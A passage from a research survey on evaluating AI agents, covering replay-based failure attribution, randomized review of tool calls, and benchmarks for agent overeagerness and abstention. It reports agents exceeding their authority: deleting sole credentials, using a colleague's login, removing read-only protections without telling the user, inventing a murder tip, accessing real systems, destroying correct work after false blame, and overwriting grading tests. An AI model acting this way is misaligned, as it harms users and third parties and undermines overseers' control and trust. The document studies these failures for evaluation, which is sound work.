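CRS(step) = 1 if the run succeeds after at least one of the K corrections, and 0 otherwise

The trouble is that agents sometimes succeed on a second try whatever anyone changes. Suppose that happens 10% of the time. If a step had nothing to do with the failure, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds anyway is

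1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

The rule would therefore flag a harmless step 41% of the time. Bonagiri and colleagues used three tries, which lowers the rate to 27%. In a run with 20 harmless steps, about five would still be wrongly flagged on average. More tries raise the error rate, although more data should normally make a test more reliable.

Reruns sometimes succeed by luck. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) compared ways of repairing web tasks that teams of agents had failed. Restarting the task with no guidance repaired 6.9% of failures, compared with 3.7% when a critic gave feedback. In one case, the agents returned the accepted answer, 30%, on a fresh attempt, although nobody had found or fixed the original mistake. The agents acknowledged that they had relied on general historical patterns instead of the evidence the task required.

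Luck may have distorted CausalFlow's results less than the calculation suggests, since most repaired runs had only one or two steps with a score of 1. But the system reran the agent's work on only one of four benchmarks, a set of programming problems. On the other three, it predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%), and 354 of those repairs come from the three benchmarks with predicted outcomes.

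Requiring more than one success helps prevent luck from confirming a wrong diagnosis. Ma and colleagues rerun each correction three times and accept the diagnosis only if at least two reruns succeed. If 10% of reruns succeeded by luck, a wrong diagnosis would pass this test just 2.8% of the time. They reject a diagnosis only if the agents carried out the correction and still made little progress. This is sensible, but it left between 29% and 67% of diagnoses undecided, often because the agents ignored the corrected instruction or couldn't follow it. A fixed threshold also fails when lucky successes are common. If half of all reruns succeeded anyway, a wrong diagnosis would pass half the time.

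### A placebo for replays

Medical trials deal with spontaneous recovery by giving some patients a placebo. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, do the same for agents. Their placebo is the agent's original action, replayed at the same step with the same number of fresh continuations. They define *causal repair* as

causal repair = (successes with the replacement / k) − (successes with the original action / k)

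Here k is the number of continuations of each kind, which they set to 5. They report the result in percentage points.

In one task, an agent had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. The run lasted 44 steps and failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. DeepSeek V4 Pro, one of the models asked to diagnose the failure, proposed a different email at step 43. With that email, the agent succeeded in 4 of 5 continuations, compared with 1 of 5 with its original email, so the causal repair was 80% − 20% = +60 points.

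Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund at step 42. The agent succeeded in none of the five continuations after that change, but in three of a separate five in which it repeated its own refund, so the change scored −60. The agent's chance of recovering by itself evidently differed between steps 42 and 43, so the placebo has to use the same step as the replacement.

Five continuations of each kind are too few to settle a single case. If DeepSeek's email had made no difference, five total successes would still split at least as favourably as four to one about 10% of the time. The score is much more informative when averaged over many failures.

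Canale and Soulis applied the method to 62 failures in a simulated back office of an online shop, where agents issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. To exclude failures that looked like bad luck, they kept only those where the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task and where replaying its own first irreversible action led to success at most one time in five. Before replacing an action, their software re-executed the earlier steps and checked that every tool reply was identical to the original.

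Thirteen models then diagnosed the failures. Each was given the whole run, was told that it had failed, and could replace one action. The software removed or shortened free text in the replacement so that a model could not use it to pass instructions to the agent.

| Diagnosis | Success after replay | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, the highest score | 55.8% | +51.3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, the lowest score | 34.5% | +32.3 |
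| The agent's own action at a random step | 27.7% | −0.6 |

The placebo in the last row, which replays the agent's own action at a random step, led to success more than a quarter of the time, even among failures chosen for being persistent. Without the placebo for comparison, a diagnosis with no content would have looked fairly useful.

The results don't reliably rank the models. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting, and Haiku 5.5 gained 15.2 points when Canale and Soulis raised that setting. Every failure came from a small model in one simulated business, and two-thirds came from a single model, so the scores may not carry over to stronger agents.

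Always naming the last step lowered the score on this test. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose any step and +28.1 when it had to choose the last one. It still scored well above zero with that restriction because some runs lacked only one final action. When models freely chose the last step, the agent succeeded 90% of the time.

### A step that repairs a run need not have caused the failure

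Canale and Soulis say that causal repair does not measure the original cause. They imagine an agent that fails to read the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. Making it read the policy at step 5 could repair the run, and so could entering the right amount at step 40. Both corrections would deserve credit, even though the agent got the amount wrong because it hadn't read the policy.

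The late-delivery run also had more than one possible correction. Claude Fable 5.1 ignored the email and had the agent look up an order at step 34. Three of five continuations from that action succeeded, compared with none from the original action, so it also scored +60. Ma and colleagues likewise found that several different corrections could each repair the same failed run.

An operator who needs to rescue a task can use either correction, and the later one leaves less for the agent to get wrong afterwards. The earlier one is more useful to a developer who wants to stop the mistake from recurring, because a late replacement can succeed just by doing the agent's work for it. For example, substituting a correct refund at step 40 would not explain why the agent skipped the policy.

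*Who&When Pro* (2026) creates failed runs whose cause is known. It replays the first part of a successful run exactly, then inserts one error, and it produced 12,326 failed runs this way. These runs test whether a model can find a cause more cleanly than runs whose causes were labeled by reading them. But inserted errors may not resemble the ones agents make by themselves, particularly when a natural failure builds up over several steps.

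### Is the restored run the same run?

Every method so far assumes the developer can restore an earlier state. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested that assumption with 24 saved states in a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random. A fixed script chose the actions, so no language model added randomness.

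The saved copies passed an identity check, yet the restored runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20% of the time. The copies had left out the current position in the sequence of random numbers that determined which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that too, all 24 matched.

The error showed up only when restored copies were compared with the original run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating all its earlier steps. Comparing the copies with one another would not have revealed it, because all five copies of each state started from the same wrong position and behaved identically. Pakhomov and Nijkamp want anyone who blames a failure on something earlier in a run to report how often an unedited replay matches the original.

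It is unclear how much this matters for verdicts, since the final grade was the same in every case. A placebo also gives some protection, because the replacement and the original action start from the same restored state, which makes the comparison between them fair. If the restored state is wrong, the comparison is still fair, but it applies to a situation the agent never faced.

Restoring the state may be impossible outside a simulation. Liu and Li (2026) point to hidden state, irreversible operations and external services that change in the meantime (*Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*). For example, restoring a shop's database doesn't undo the effect of a wrong email that a customer has already read.

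### Randomly reviewing decisions instead

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without restoring anything. Each time an agent proposes a tool call, the software in effect flips a new coin to decide whether a second model reviews the proposal before anything happens or the call goes ahead without review. After many runs, an evaluator can estimate how much review helps at each kind of decision.

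Suppose agents propose 200 order cancellations, and coin flips send 100 of them to review. If 70 of the reviewed proposals come from runs that succeed, compared with 60 of the other 100, review at that point raises the success rate by about 10 percentage points. Because the selection was random, the reviewed cancellations should not be systematically easier or harder than the rest.

Formally, the effect of reviewing one proposal is

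b(h) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | H = h]

Y(1) is the final outcome of the run if this proposal goes to review, and Y(0) is the outcome if it does not. H is everything recorded up to that point, including the proposed call, and h is a particular history. Averaging b(h) over all proposals of one kind, such as cancellations, gives the average effect of review for that kind.

The answer also depends on what happens later in the run, since a second review might catch what the first one missed. Sawarni and colleagues therefore estimate three quantities:

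- the effect of reviewing this proposal while later reviews remain random
- the effect of reviewing this proposal if there are no later reviews
- the gain from reviewing every proposal of one kind throughout the run, compared with never reviewing anything

All three rest on four assumptions:

- The recorded outcome is the one that this sequence of reviews would produce.
- Given the history so far, chance alone decides which proposals go to review.
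- Every choice needed for the comparison had some chance of occurring.
- One run does not affect another.

The coin flip satisfies the second condition and largely satisfies the third. The last condition holds in a simulator that starts afresh each time, but it could fail in a real business if several agents edit the same records.

The first quantity is the most trustworthy. Sawarni and colleagues use a model's predictions to reduce noise, but the estimate stays unbiased even if those predictions are poor, because the coin-flip probabilities are known. The other two quantities require more assumptions. In a run with ten proposals, the chance that none goes to review is 1 in 1,024, so the data contain very few examples of an agent working alone. The researchers fill this gap with a statistical model of how the effect of review varies with the history, and their estimates of these two quantities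 can be wrong if that model is wrong.

### Where review helped

GPT-6 Luna reviewed proposals by two weaker agents on the retail tasks from τ-bench. It could approve a call, replace it or suggest a question for the customer. Each agent completed 2,280 runs.

For the GPT-5 nano agent, reviewing either reads or writes raised the chance of success. Among the writes, the effect was clearly positive for cancelling orders and changing the items in them, but uncertain for changing payments. Among the reads, it was positive for identifying the customer and looking up order details. A run can go wrong at those reads long before it changes anything, and a list of writes would leave them out. For the Claude Haiku 5.5 agent, reviewing reads made almost no difference on average, although it helped when the agent looked up account details.

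Sawarni and colleagues also checked the estimates that depend on their statistical model. They tested nine rules, each of which reviews every call of one kind and no others, by running the GPT-5 nano agent 456 times under each rule. All nine did better than no review. For eight of them, the directly measured gain fell within the 95% interval that the model had estimated from the randomized runs. This suggests that one set of randomized runs can replace a separate experiment on each rule, at least for this agent and these tasks.

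The results from ToolSandbox, a simulated phone with contacts, messages and reminders, are less certain. The benchmark gives partial credit, and each agent completed 3,096 runs. For GPT-5 nano, reviewing calls in the broad time-and-calculations category added 1.8 points to the score, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 3.8. Within that category, reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time added 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). This apparent benefit could be due to chance, because the researchers examined 49 overlapping groups of calls and did not correct for the number of comparisons. Even if review had no effect, we would expect two or three of the 49 intervals for one quantity to exclude zero. Sawarni and colleagues recommend confirming such findings in a new trial with the comparison chosen in advance.

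Random review can show that cancellations are worth checking, but not whether a cancellation ruined last Tuesday's run, which is what replay tests. The estimate also depends on both the reviewer and the agent. If the reviewer cannot recognize a mistaken payment change, reviewing payments will appear to have no effect, however many runs those mistakes ruin. A positive effect is therefore good evidence that something goes wrong at that kind of decision and that this reviewer can often correct it, but an effect of zero does not rule out that such decisions ruin runs.

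## How agents do more than they were asked

Replay and random review identify decisions that made a run fail, so they can miss unwanted actions by an agent that completes its task. A score that measures only whether the agent reached its goal can miss them too, and can even encourage the agent to do more than it was asked.

Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a failing test in a program. The agent thinks there is a 20% chance that the fix also requires a change to a shared settings file. Changing the file raises the agent's expected score whenever

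p · V > (1 − p) · C

Here p is the probability that the task requires the change, V is the score for completing the task, and C is the penalty for an unnecessary change. If V is 10 and C is 5, the left side is 2 and the right side is 4, so the agent should leave the file alone. If the evaluator checks only whether the test passes, C is 0, and the agent gains by changing the file however unlikely the change is to help.

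Training on such a score could teach an agent to make every change that might help. Moonshot's findings about its Kimi K3 model offer some suggestive evidence of this. Lim and Neo (2026) note in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* that Moonshot found K3 excessively proactive when it met minor problems or unclear requests and speculated that training on long tasks was the reason.

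### What counts as overeager

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, studied coding agents, which can edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer. They call an action *overeager* if it meets two conditions:

- The action is outside the set that the user's request authorizes, explicitly or implicitly.
- It either changes the state or reads data that the evaluator has listed as sensitive, such as login keys or the history of typed commands.

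This is close to the definition of collateral damage, but it also covers some actions that only read data. An agent that opens a password file without permission has overstepped even if it doesn't change the file.

In one scenario from Qu and colleagues, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash and two belong to the project. The fifth, called ".env.old", looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials that the company's live systems need. A cautious agent would delete the two trash files and ask about the rest. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted all five. The test's completion check still passed because it required only that a trash file be removed. Three of the four products tested on this scenario destroyed the credentials.

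### Making sure that a careful agent can pass

A test of overeager behaviour is useless if every agent fails it or none does. Qu and colleagues therefore checked each scenario before running any real agent on it. Each scenario contains *traps*, which are rules that detect particular forbidden actions, such as deleting ".env.old". The check works as follows:

1. Write three scripts that carry out the task in a cautious, a moderate and an overeager way.
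2. Record the set of traps that each script triggers.
3. Keep the scenario only if the sets satisfy the condition below.

T(cautious) ⊆ T(moderate) ⊆ T(overeager), with T(cautious) ≠ T(overeager)

T is the set of traps triggered, and ⊆ means that everything in the first set is also in the second. In the tidying example, a script that deleted only the trash would trigger no traps, and one that deleted everything would trigger three. If both scripts triggered the same traps, the researchers would reject the scenario because they could not use it to distinguish caution from excess. They also required that an agent be able to complete the task without triggering any trap.

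These checks guarantee that the scenarios respond to caution as the designers understand it. They don't show that users would set the same limits, because the designers wrote both the traps and the scripts.

The finished test, OverEager-Bench, has 500 scenarios. Its software intercepts the agent's commands, reads the product's own event log and compares the files before and after the run, to catch as many actions as possible. The event log is necessary because an agent's built-in editing tool can change a file without issuing a command. The software then applies fixed rules to determine whether the agent triggered a trap. A human reviewer checked a sample of 50 runs and found no overeager run that the rules had missed, but disagreed with about a quarter of those they had flagged. These false alarms, which all came from a single scenario category out of 24, probably make the published rates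 somewhat too high.

### One sentence about scope

Before running the full test, Qu and colleagues gave Claude Code 76 scenarios, each in two versions that differed only in whether they stated what the user had consented to. Claude Code can run on models from several companies, and the researchers tried three.

| Model running in Claude Code | Overeager with scope stated | Overeager without it |
|---|---|---|
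| GLM-4.6 | 0.0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

Qu and colleagues conclude that when a test states the permitted scope, agents match their actions to that text instead of inferring the limits. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, interprets the result the same way. But stating the scope also gives agents real information, and it would probably make a human contractor overstep less often too. Evaluators should therefore leave the statement out when testing whether agents can infer limits, but users who want to avoid damage should include it.

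The size of the benefit is uncertain. The researchers chose these 76 scenarios by hand. When they varied four other features of the scenarios at the same time, the effect for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. When they repeated the test with a different random seed, MiniMax-M2.7 was overeager in 6.6% of runs without the statement, compared with 21.1% the first time.

### Which products overstep?

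The full test covered about 7,500 runs by four products and six models. Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI generally act without asking, while the open-source OpenHands stops to ask before continuing. The table gives the overeager rates for the three models that ran in every product.

| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
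| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% | 69.9% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% | 73.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% | 71.6% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% | 74.8% |

The same Sonnet model overstepped in 27.7% of runs in Claude Code but only 1.1% in OpenHands. Asking did not seem to reduce the share of tasks completed. However, the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out. If some of those runs stalled on an unanswered question, the table understates how much asking reduced completion.

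A second test by the same seven researchers complicates the picture. OverEager-Bench gives every agent the same scenarios, so it can miss an agent's particular weaknesses. Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SNARE*, instead search for the situations in which each combination of product and model is most likely to overstep. They sort scenarios into 120 groups, made up of 24 kinds of excess action and five ways of expressing permission, from an explicit "yes" to silence to an explicit "no". The search repeats three steps:

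1. For each group, estimate how often the agent oversteps. The estimate is a probability distribution, Beta(1 + overeager runs, 1 + other runs), so it starts out completely uncertain.
2. Draw one plausible rate at random from each group's distribution, and run scenarios from the ten groups with the highest draws.
3. Update the estimates with the results.

If an agent oversteps in three of its first ten runs in a group, the distribution becomes Beta(4, 8), which has a mean of one third. A group with few runs has a wide distribution, so it will sometimes produce a high draw and be chosen again. This method is called *Thompson sampling*. Quotas ensure that each kind of excess action gets between 15 and 30 of the 500 runs. The software also adds text or files that nudge the agent towards overstepping.

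Agents overstepped in 19.51% of 10,000 runs. That figure measures how often this search could provoke excess action, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower. Rates ranged from 4.8% for Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex to 57.2% for OpenHands with GLM-5.

OpenHands had the lowest rates on the first test and the highest on the second. The difference between GLM-4.6 and the newer GLM-5 can't fully explain this, because OpenHands also overstepped about 2.4 times as often as Codex CLI when both ran MiniMax-M2. The scenarios, the added pressure or a stricter rule in the second test, which flags any file the agent adds or deletes without being asked, may also have contributed. In both tests, the choice of product affected the rate more than the choice of model. But the safest product was different in each, so neither test is a good basis for choosing one.

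### Continuing real sessions

Capable models increasingly recognize artificial tests and behave differently in them. Lim and Neo tried to avoid this by starting from 100 public recordings of programmers doing real work with Claude Code. They cut each recording off partway through and had a language model, the auditor, continue the session by writing the user's messages and the results of the agent's tool calls. The model under test wrote the agent's side.

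A language-model judge found the continuations about as realistic as the original sessions. When comparing each with other real sessions, it picked the continuations as more realistic 42% of the time, the original sessions 43%, and scenarios that an auditor had invented from scratch 29%. In the 900 audits, no model stated that it was being tested, although five runs contained some sign of suspicion.

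The auditor steered each session towards one of three situations.

| Situation | What counts as overstepping | Rate across three models | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks only "how" and "why" questions | Editing, creating or deleting a file | 6% to 31% | Kimi K3 |
| The user's login fails, and a colleague's is nearby | Using the colleague's login | 1% to 6% | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| A file that the agent needs to edit is read-only | Getting around the protection | 87% to 94% | GPT-5.6 Terra |

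A separate judge scored how far the agent went beyond what the user wanted and how serious the consequences were, each from 1 to 10. These scores can differ a lot. Publishing code under a colleague's name goes well beyond the request but may break nothing, whereas deleting a single extra file could destroy the only copy. About seven in ten runs were harmless on this measure, with an overall score of 1, and the models' averages ranged from 1.38 to 1.53.

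The worst runs are more worrying than the averages. DeepSeek V4 Pro used a colleague's account without authorization to submit code for review. When the user objected and asked whether it could withdraw the submission, it did so by using the colleague's account again, also without authorization. GPT-5.6 Terra tried to unlock a read-only file and failed. It correctly worked out that someone had protected the file on purpose, then removed the protection, edited the file and continued for another sixty messages without telling the user.

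The very high rate for read-only files is hard to interpret by itself, because an agent could reasonably take the error as a sign of a broken permission. Lim and Neo therefore repeated the 100 sessions with a written project rule against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro no longer bypassed the protection in any session, but Kimi K3 still did in 13. In one of these, it acknowledged the rule as a hard constraint and concluded, "I need to work around it."

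Kimi got around the protection far less often under the rule, but its average overeagerness score rose slightly, from 1.78 to 1.89. A likely reason is that the same action is a more serious breach once someone has forbidden it.

DeepSeek V4 Flash was both auditor and judge, and no real files were at risk. The models were continuing work that Claude had begun, which may have affected their behaviour. The effect of the written rule is the strongest result, because the sessions were otherwise the same.

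### A false tip to the police

Agents have also overstepped on real websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed fee or access-token requirements for data, and submitted sensitive forms. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. GPT-5.6 Terra similarly worked around the restriction on the read-only file.

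In one case, Anthropic asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and filled in the tip form. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, who learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October.

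The tip did little harm, but only by luck, and it is hard to settle whether Claude had permission to send it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the instructions, which forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". An evaluator who relied on this list might have cleared the agent, since a form is not obviously destructive. But few people would say the task permitted inventing evidence in a murder case, so a list of prohibitions is a poor substitute for an authorization set.

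Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the four in its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), in which Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Only 9.2 million of the transcripts showed signs of internet access, so the smaller number is the better guide to how rare such incidents are. The search did not cover outside tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in one such test, by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs.

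### Damaging correct work after a false accusation

Agents can also do too much when somebody complains. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* with CAVE-Bench, a set of 365 tasks. In each task, the work is correct and the agent can find evidence supporting it, but someone wrongly blames the work for a later problem. The facts that would disprove the accusation are in a system the agent can't reach, so the agent should leave the work alone and ask for more evidence.

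In one task, an infrastructure manager blames a website's security certificate for an error and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent can see that the company approved this certificate and has no replacement. GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged both facts but still removed the certificate, which took the site's secure connection offline. Three other models kept it and asked the certificate provider to check.

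Mao and colleagues measure harm by replaying a fixed set of events on the state that the agent leaves behind:

harm = events that fail / all events

For the certificate, the events are 60 attempts to connect securely. All of them succeed before the accusation and fail once the certificate is gone. This avoids the problem of inherited state, because the work is known to be correct and only the agent can damage it.

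Across the 14 models, all running in Claude Code, the share of runs that damaged correct work ranged from 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5 to 60.06% for MiniMax-M2.7. Weaker models mostly accepted the blame and made the damaging change. Stronger models did less damage, but often made the change after citing the evidence against it. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had already made full use of the evidence, so recognizing that a change is unjustified is evidently not enough to prevent it.

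The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-9B, accepted the blame in 68.7% of runs, although every accusation was false. This supports Breunig's point in *Proactivity Can Read as Sabotage* (2026) that a model's apology isn't evidence of anything. An evaluator who asks an agent whether it caused a problem may get a false confession.

Mao and colleagues tried three remedies on GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3 in four products. Without any remedy, the models damaged the work in 41.9% of runs.

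| Remedy | Runs with damage |
|---|---|
| An instruction to find new, checkable evidence before undoing verified work | 13.2% |
| Software that blocks destructive actions until the agent cites such evidence or the user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same block, but only when the agent seems to be accepting blame or ignoring evidence | 10.8% |

These are large improvements, and the instruction is very easy to add. But every accusation in CAVE-Bench is false, so an agent that ignored all complaints would do no damage. The results therefore don't measure how often the same remedies would stop an agent from fixing a real fault.

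These cases also differ from the tidying example because a manager who says "sort it out" has arguably permitted the agent to change the certificate. The agent's mistake was to make a drastic change without good reason, and an authorization set that allowed any change to the certificate would not rule that out.

### When doing more is welcome

People often want more than they ask for. If an agent fixes a bug and finds the same bug in the next function, many programmers would be annoyed if it left the second one alone, but others would object to the extra fix, particularly if a colleague was already working on that function. Breunig, responding to users who had accused Claude of secretly sabotaging their projects, argues that unrequested initiative can look like sabotage.

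Scope can be unclear even to people who study the question. Lim and Neo had a person check ten of the sessions in which users asked only questions. The person disagreed with the automated judge on three of them because the agent had edited only comments or documents, not the working program. After adjusting for how they chose the ten, Lim and Neo estimate that the person would accept only about 55% of the judge's positive verdicts. They still counted any edit, which makes the rates easier to reproduce, but a user who asks "why is this slow?" might welcome a corrected comment with the answer.

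A similar doubt affects one of the main examples in *SNARE*. The user asks an agent to move a database to a new format and reuse the existing configuration. The agent opens a settings file, finds the production password and copies it into a new file, where other people could see it. Copying the password was clearly a mistake. *SNARE* also counts opening the file as out of scope, although an agent told to reuse the configuration could reasonably think it had to look there.

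Asking would resolve many of these doubts, but it takes up the user's time. If the agent would otherwise go ahead, a question is worthwhile when

p · D > q

An agent should ask before acting when pD > q, where p is the probability that the user would object, D is the damage done in that case, and q is the burden of the interruption. Suppose an interruption takes two minutes of the user's time. The agent should never ask before deleting a temporary file that takes one minute to recreate, because recreating the file takes less time than the interruption. If replacing the production credentials would take five hours, it should ask before deleting them whenever the chance of an objection is above 2/300, or about 0.7%.

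By this reasoning, the ideal agent in the tidying example would delete the trash without asking but check with the user about ".env.old". A product that asks before every step would waste the user's time on the trash, and a user who has approved twenty harmless deletions may approve the twenty-first without reading it. But asking selectively works only if the agent notices the risk. An agent that mistakes the credentials for trash will set p close to zero and delete them without asking.

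## How doing nothing can win, and scores that neither extreme can win

An agent that does nothing is useless, but it never oversteps, so it would have a spotless record on OverEager-Bench, SNARE and CAVE-Bench. A test that penalizes only overstepping therefore rewards inaction. Checking only whether the goal was met creates the opposite problem of rewarding agents that overstep. Doing nothing can score well when the inherited state already satisfies the check, when the score counts only mistakes, or when an impact penalty outweighs the reward for any action.

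### When the inherited state already passes

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to cancel and refund a non-refundable ticket. A good agent looks up the booking, checks the rules and refuses. This correctly leaves the database unchanged, but so does an agent that never reads the request. τ-bench checks the final database and, on some tasks, also checks for certain text in the agent's replies. A task like this one requires no such text, so both agents pass.

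Zhu and colleagues found the flaw while assessing ten widely used tests with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which covers task design, grading and reporting. They confirmed it by running an agent that returns immediately. It passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, passed only 35% of the airline tasks. A working agent can do worse than an idle one because it can break the rules and cancel the ticket. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) reports that the idle agent also beat one of OpenAI's later reasoning models.

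The team has since released a patch so that an idle agent can no longer score as high as 38%, according to the project's code page, UIUC Kang Lab's *Agentic Benchmark Checklist*. Princeton's leaderboard instead keeps only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, leaving out those with faults such as wrong answer keys or unclear instructions, according to its page *Benchmark: τ-bench (airline, clean)*. Neither repair changes the scores that developers had already published, so an old airline score is better compared with 38% than with zero.

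The checklist distinguishes two requirements. *Task validity* means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the designers want to test. *Outcome validity* means that the check passes if and only if the agent solved the task. Zhu and colleagues present the τ-bench flaw as a failure of task validity, but their detailed assessment gives τ-bench full marks for task validity and deducts the points under outcome validity. Either way, the check can't distinguish an agent that refused for a good reason from one that never started.

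τ-bench is not the only test with this problem. WebArena, which tests agents on websites, includes questions whose correct answer is "N/A". A language model grades the replies and accepts an empty one as correct, so an idle agent passes 4.4% of the tasks.

### Counting only mistakes, or charging for every change

In the customer-records example, agent A did nothing, so it spoiled no records. Ranking the five agents by fewest records spoiled would put A in a tie for first with D, which fixed a single record.

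An idle agent would also beat all eleven real models on SABench's count of collateral damage. It would meet the goal on at least 22% of the tasks, because the ambiguous tasks have no goal conditions to fail. A count of bad actions leaves out harm that an agent could easily have prevented, as with the nearly full disk, even though the agent can be to blame for it.

An impact penalty can favour inaction even when the agent also earns a reward for its task. Suppose the agent has one decision to make, and a no-op earns nothing and carries no penalty. An action that earns r and moves the world a distance d from the baseline is worthwhile only if

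r − β · d > 0

or, equivalently, if β is below r/d. Once β exceeds the highest r/d among the available actions, the agent does best by doing nothing. For the omelette, r/d was 100.

Lindner and colleagues point out that choosing β amounts to setting a constraint on the agent. If the constraint is a limit on total impact, a very large β corresponds to a limit near zero, which only an idle agent can meet. A designer has to report the task reward along with side effects, because an agent that the penalty keeps idle would do well on a test of side effects alone.

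### Idle and reckless agents as controls

An evaluator can catch many of these faults by running two very simple agents as controls before testing any real ones. The idle control exits immediately without doing anything. The reckless control does everything the user asks, and anything else that might help, without checking whether it should. If either control passes a task, success on that task is weak evidence of good judgement.

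Under the checklist, test developers should report the results of trivial agents, such as one that does nothing. Of the ten tests that Zhu and colleagues assessed, only GAIA, a test of general assistants, met this requirement, by including results for an ordinary search engine. To illustrate good reporting, they wrote a sample report for BIRD, a test of database queries, in which the idle agent scores 0%.

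They also ran an agent that replied with all the data it had. It passed 40% of τ-bench's airline tasks and 9.6% of the retail tasks, because the check accepts the required text anywhere in a reply. This agent is useful for testing whether a benchmark rewards saying too much, but not whether it rewards changing too much, since it didn't change the database. Agents that do make changes can exploit other flaws. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any job by overwriting the tests that graded its work.

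Rejecting every task that either control passes works well when a task calls for both action and restraint. In the folder-tidying example, the idle agent fails because it leaves the trash, and the reckless agent fails because it deletes the only copy of the credentials. But many useful tasks call for only one. The idle agent passes if the right response is to leave everything alone, and the reckless agent passes if the right response is to do as the user asked. Applied strictly, the rule would remove all 19 airline tasks that the idle agent passed, which provide most of the test's evidence about whether an agent can refuse. A better solution is to pair a task the agent should do with one it should decline, and give credit only if it gets both right.

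### Two tasks that differ in one detail

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of this kind, with 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The two tasks in a pair differ in one detail of the request, the environment or the tools. The agent should complete one task and decline the other, by refusing or by asking a question.

In one pair, the user asks the agent to confirm that a file holds the approved 2024 draft of a privacy law and then write a briefing from it. In the version the agent should decline, the file's details give the year as 2024, but a registry of approved reports gives 2025. In other pairs, the problem is a missing detail (such as which patient's record to send), a tool that keeps failing, or a risky action that the user may not have thought through.

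Half of the pairs ask for a change to the state and half only for information. For a change, the scoring works as follows:

1. The software checks the log for the *critical actions*, which are the writes that the request calls for.
2. A language model reads the agent's final reply, without seeing the log, and decides whether the agent acted or declined.
3. The agent passes the task it should do if it made every critical write and its reply agrees.
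4. It passes the task it should decline if it made none of those writes and its reply declines.

If the user only wants information, there are no critical writes, so the reply alone decides the result.

*Paired accuracy* is the share of pairs in which the agent passes both tasks. An agent that always acts gets every second task wrong, and so does an agent that always refuses, so both score 0%. An agent that guesses does slightly better. If it acts with probability p whatever the task contains, and always succeeds when it acts, its chance of passing both is

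p · (1 − p)

This is highest when p is one half, so guessing has an expected score of at most 25%. The idle agent that passed 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks would get zero by this measure.

The method depends on the pairs being fair. Language models wrote the tasks, and software checked that each task the agent should do was possible by running the correct steps. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 pairs and judged 94 to 98 of them well designed, so a few percent of the failures may still reflect bad tasks.

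### What 17 models did

Liu and colleagues tested 17 models that were available in May 2026. Paired accuracy ranged from 33.0% for GPT-4o to 59.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was statistically tied with Claude Opus 4.7. Thirteen models scored below 50%. Newer models have since replaced most of the 17, and each score has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, so the results are better evidence of a general weakness than of which model to choose.

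On average, the models passed 80.6% of the tasks they should have done but only 59.1% of those they should have declined. If success on one side of a pair were independent of success on the other, paired accuracy would average about 48%. The actual average was 45.7%, so being able to do a task evidently did not help a model notice when it shouldn't do it.

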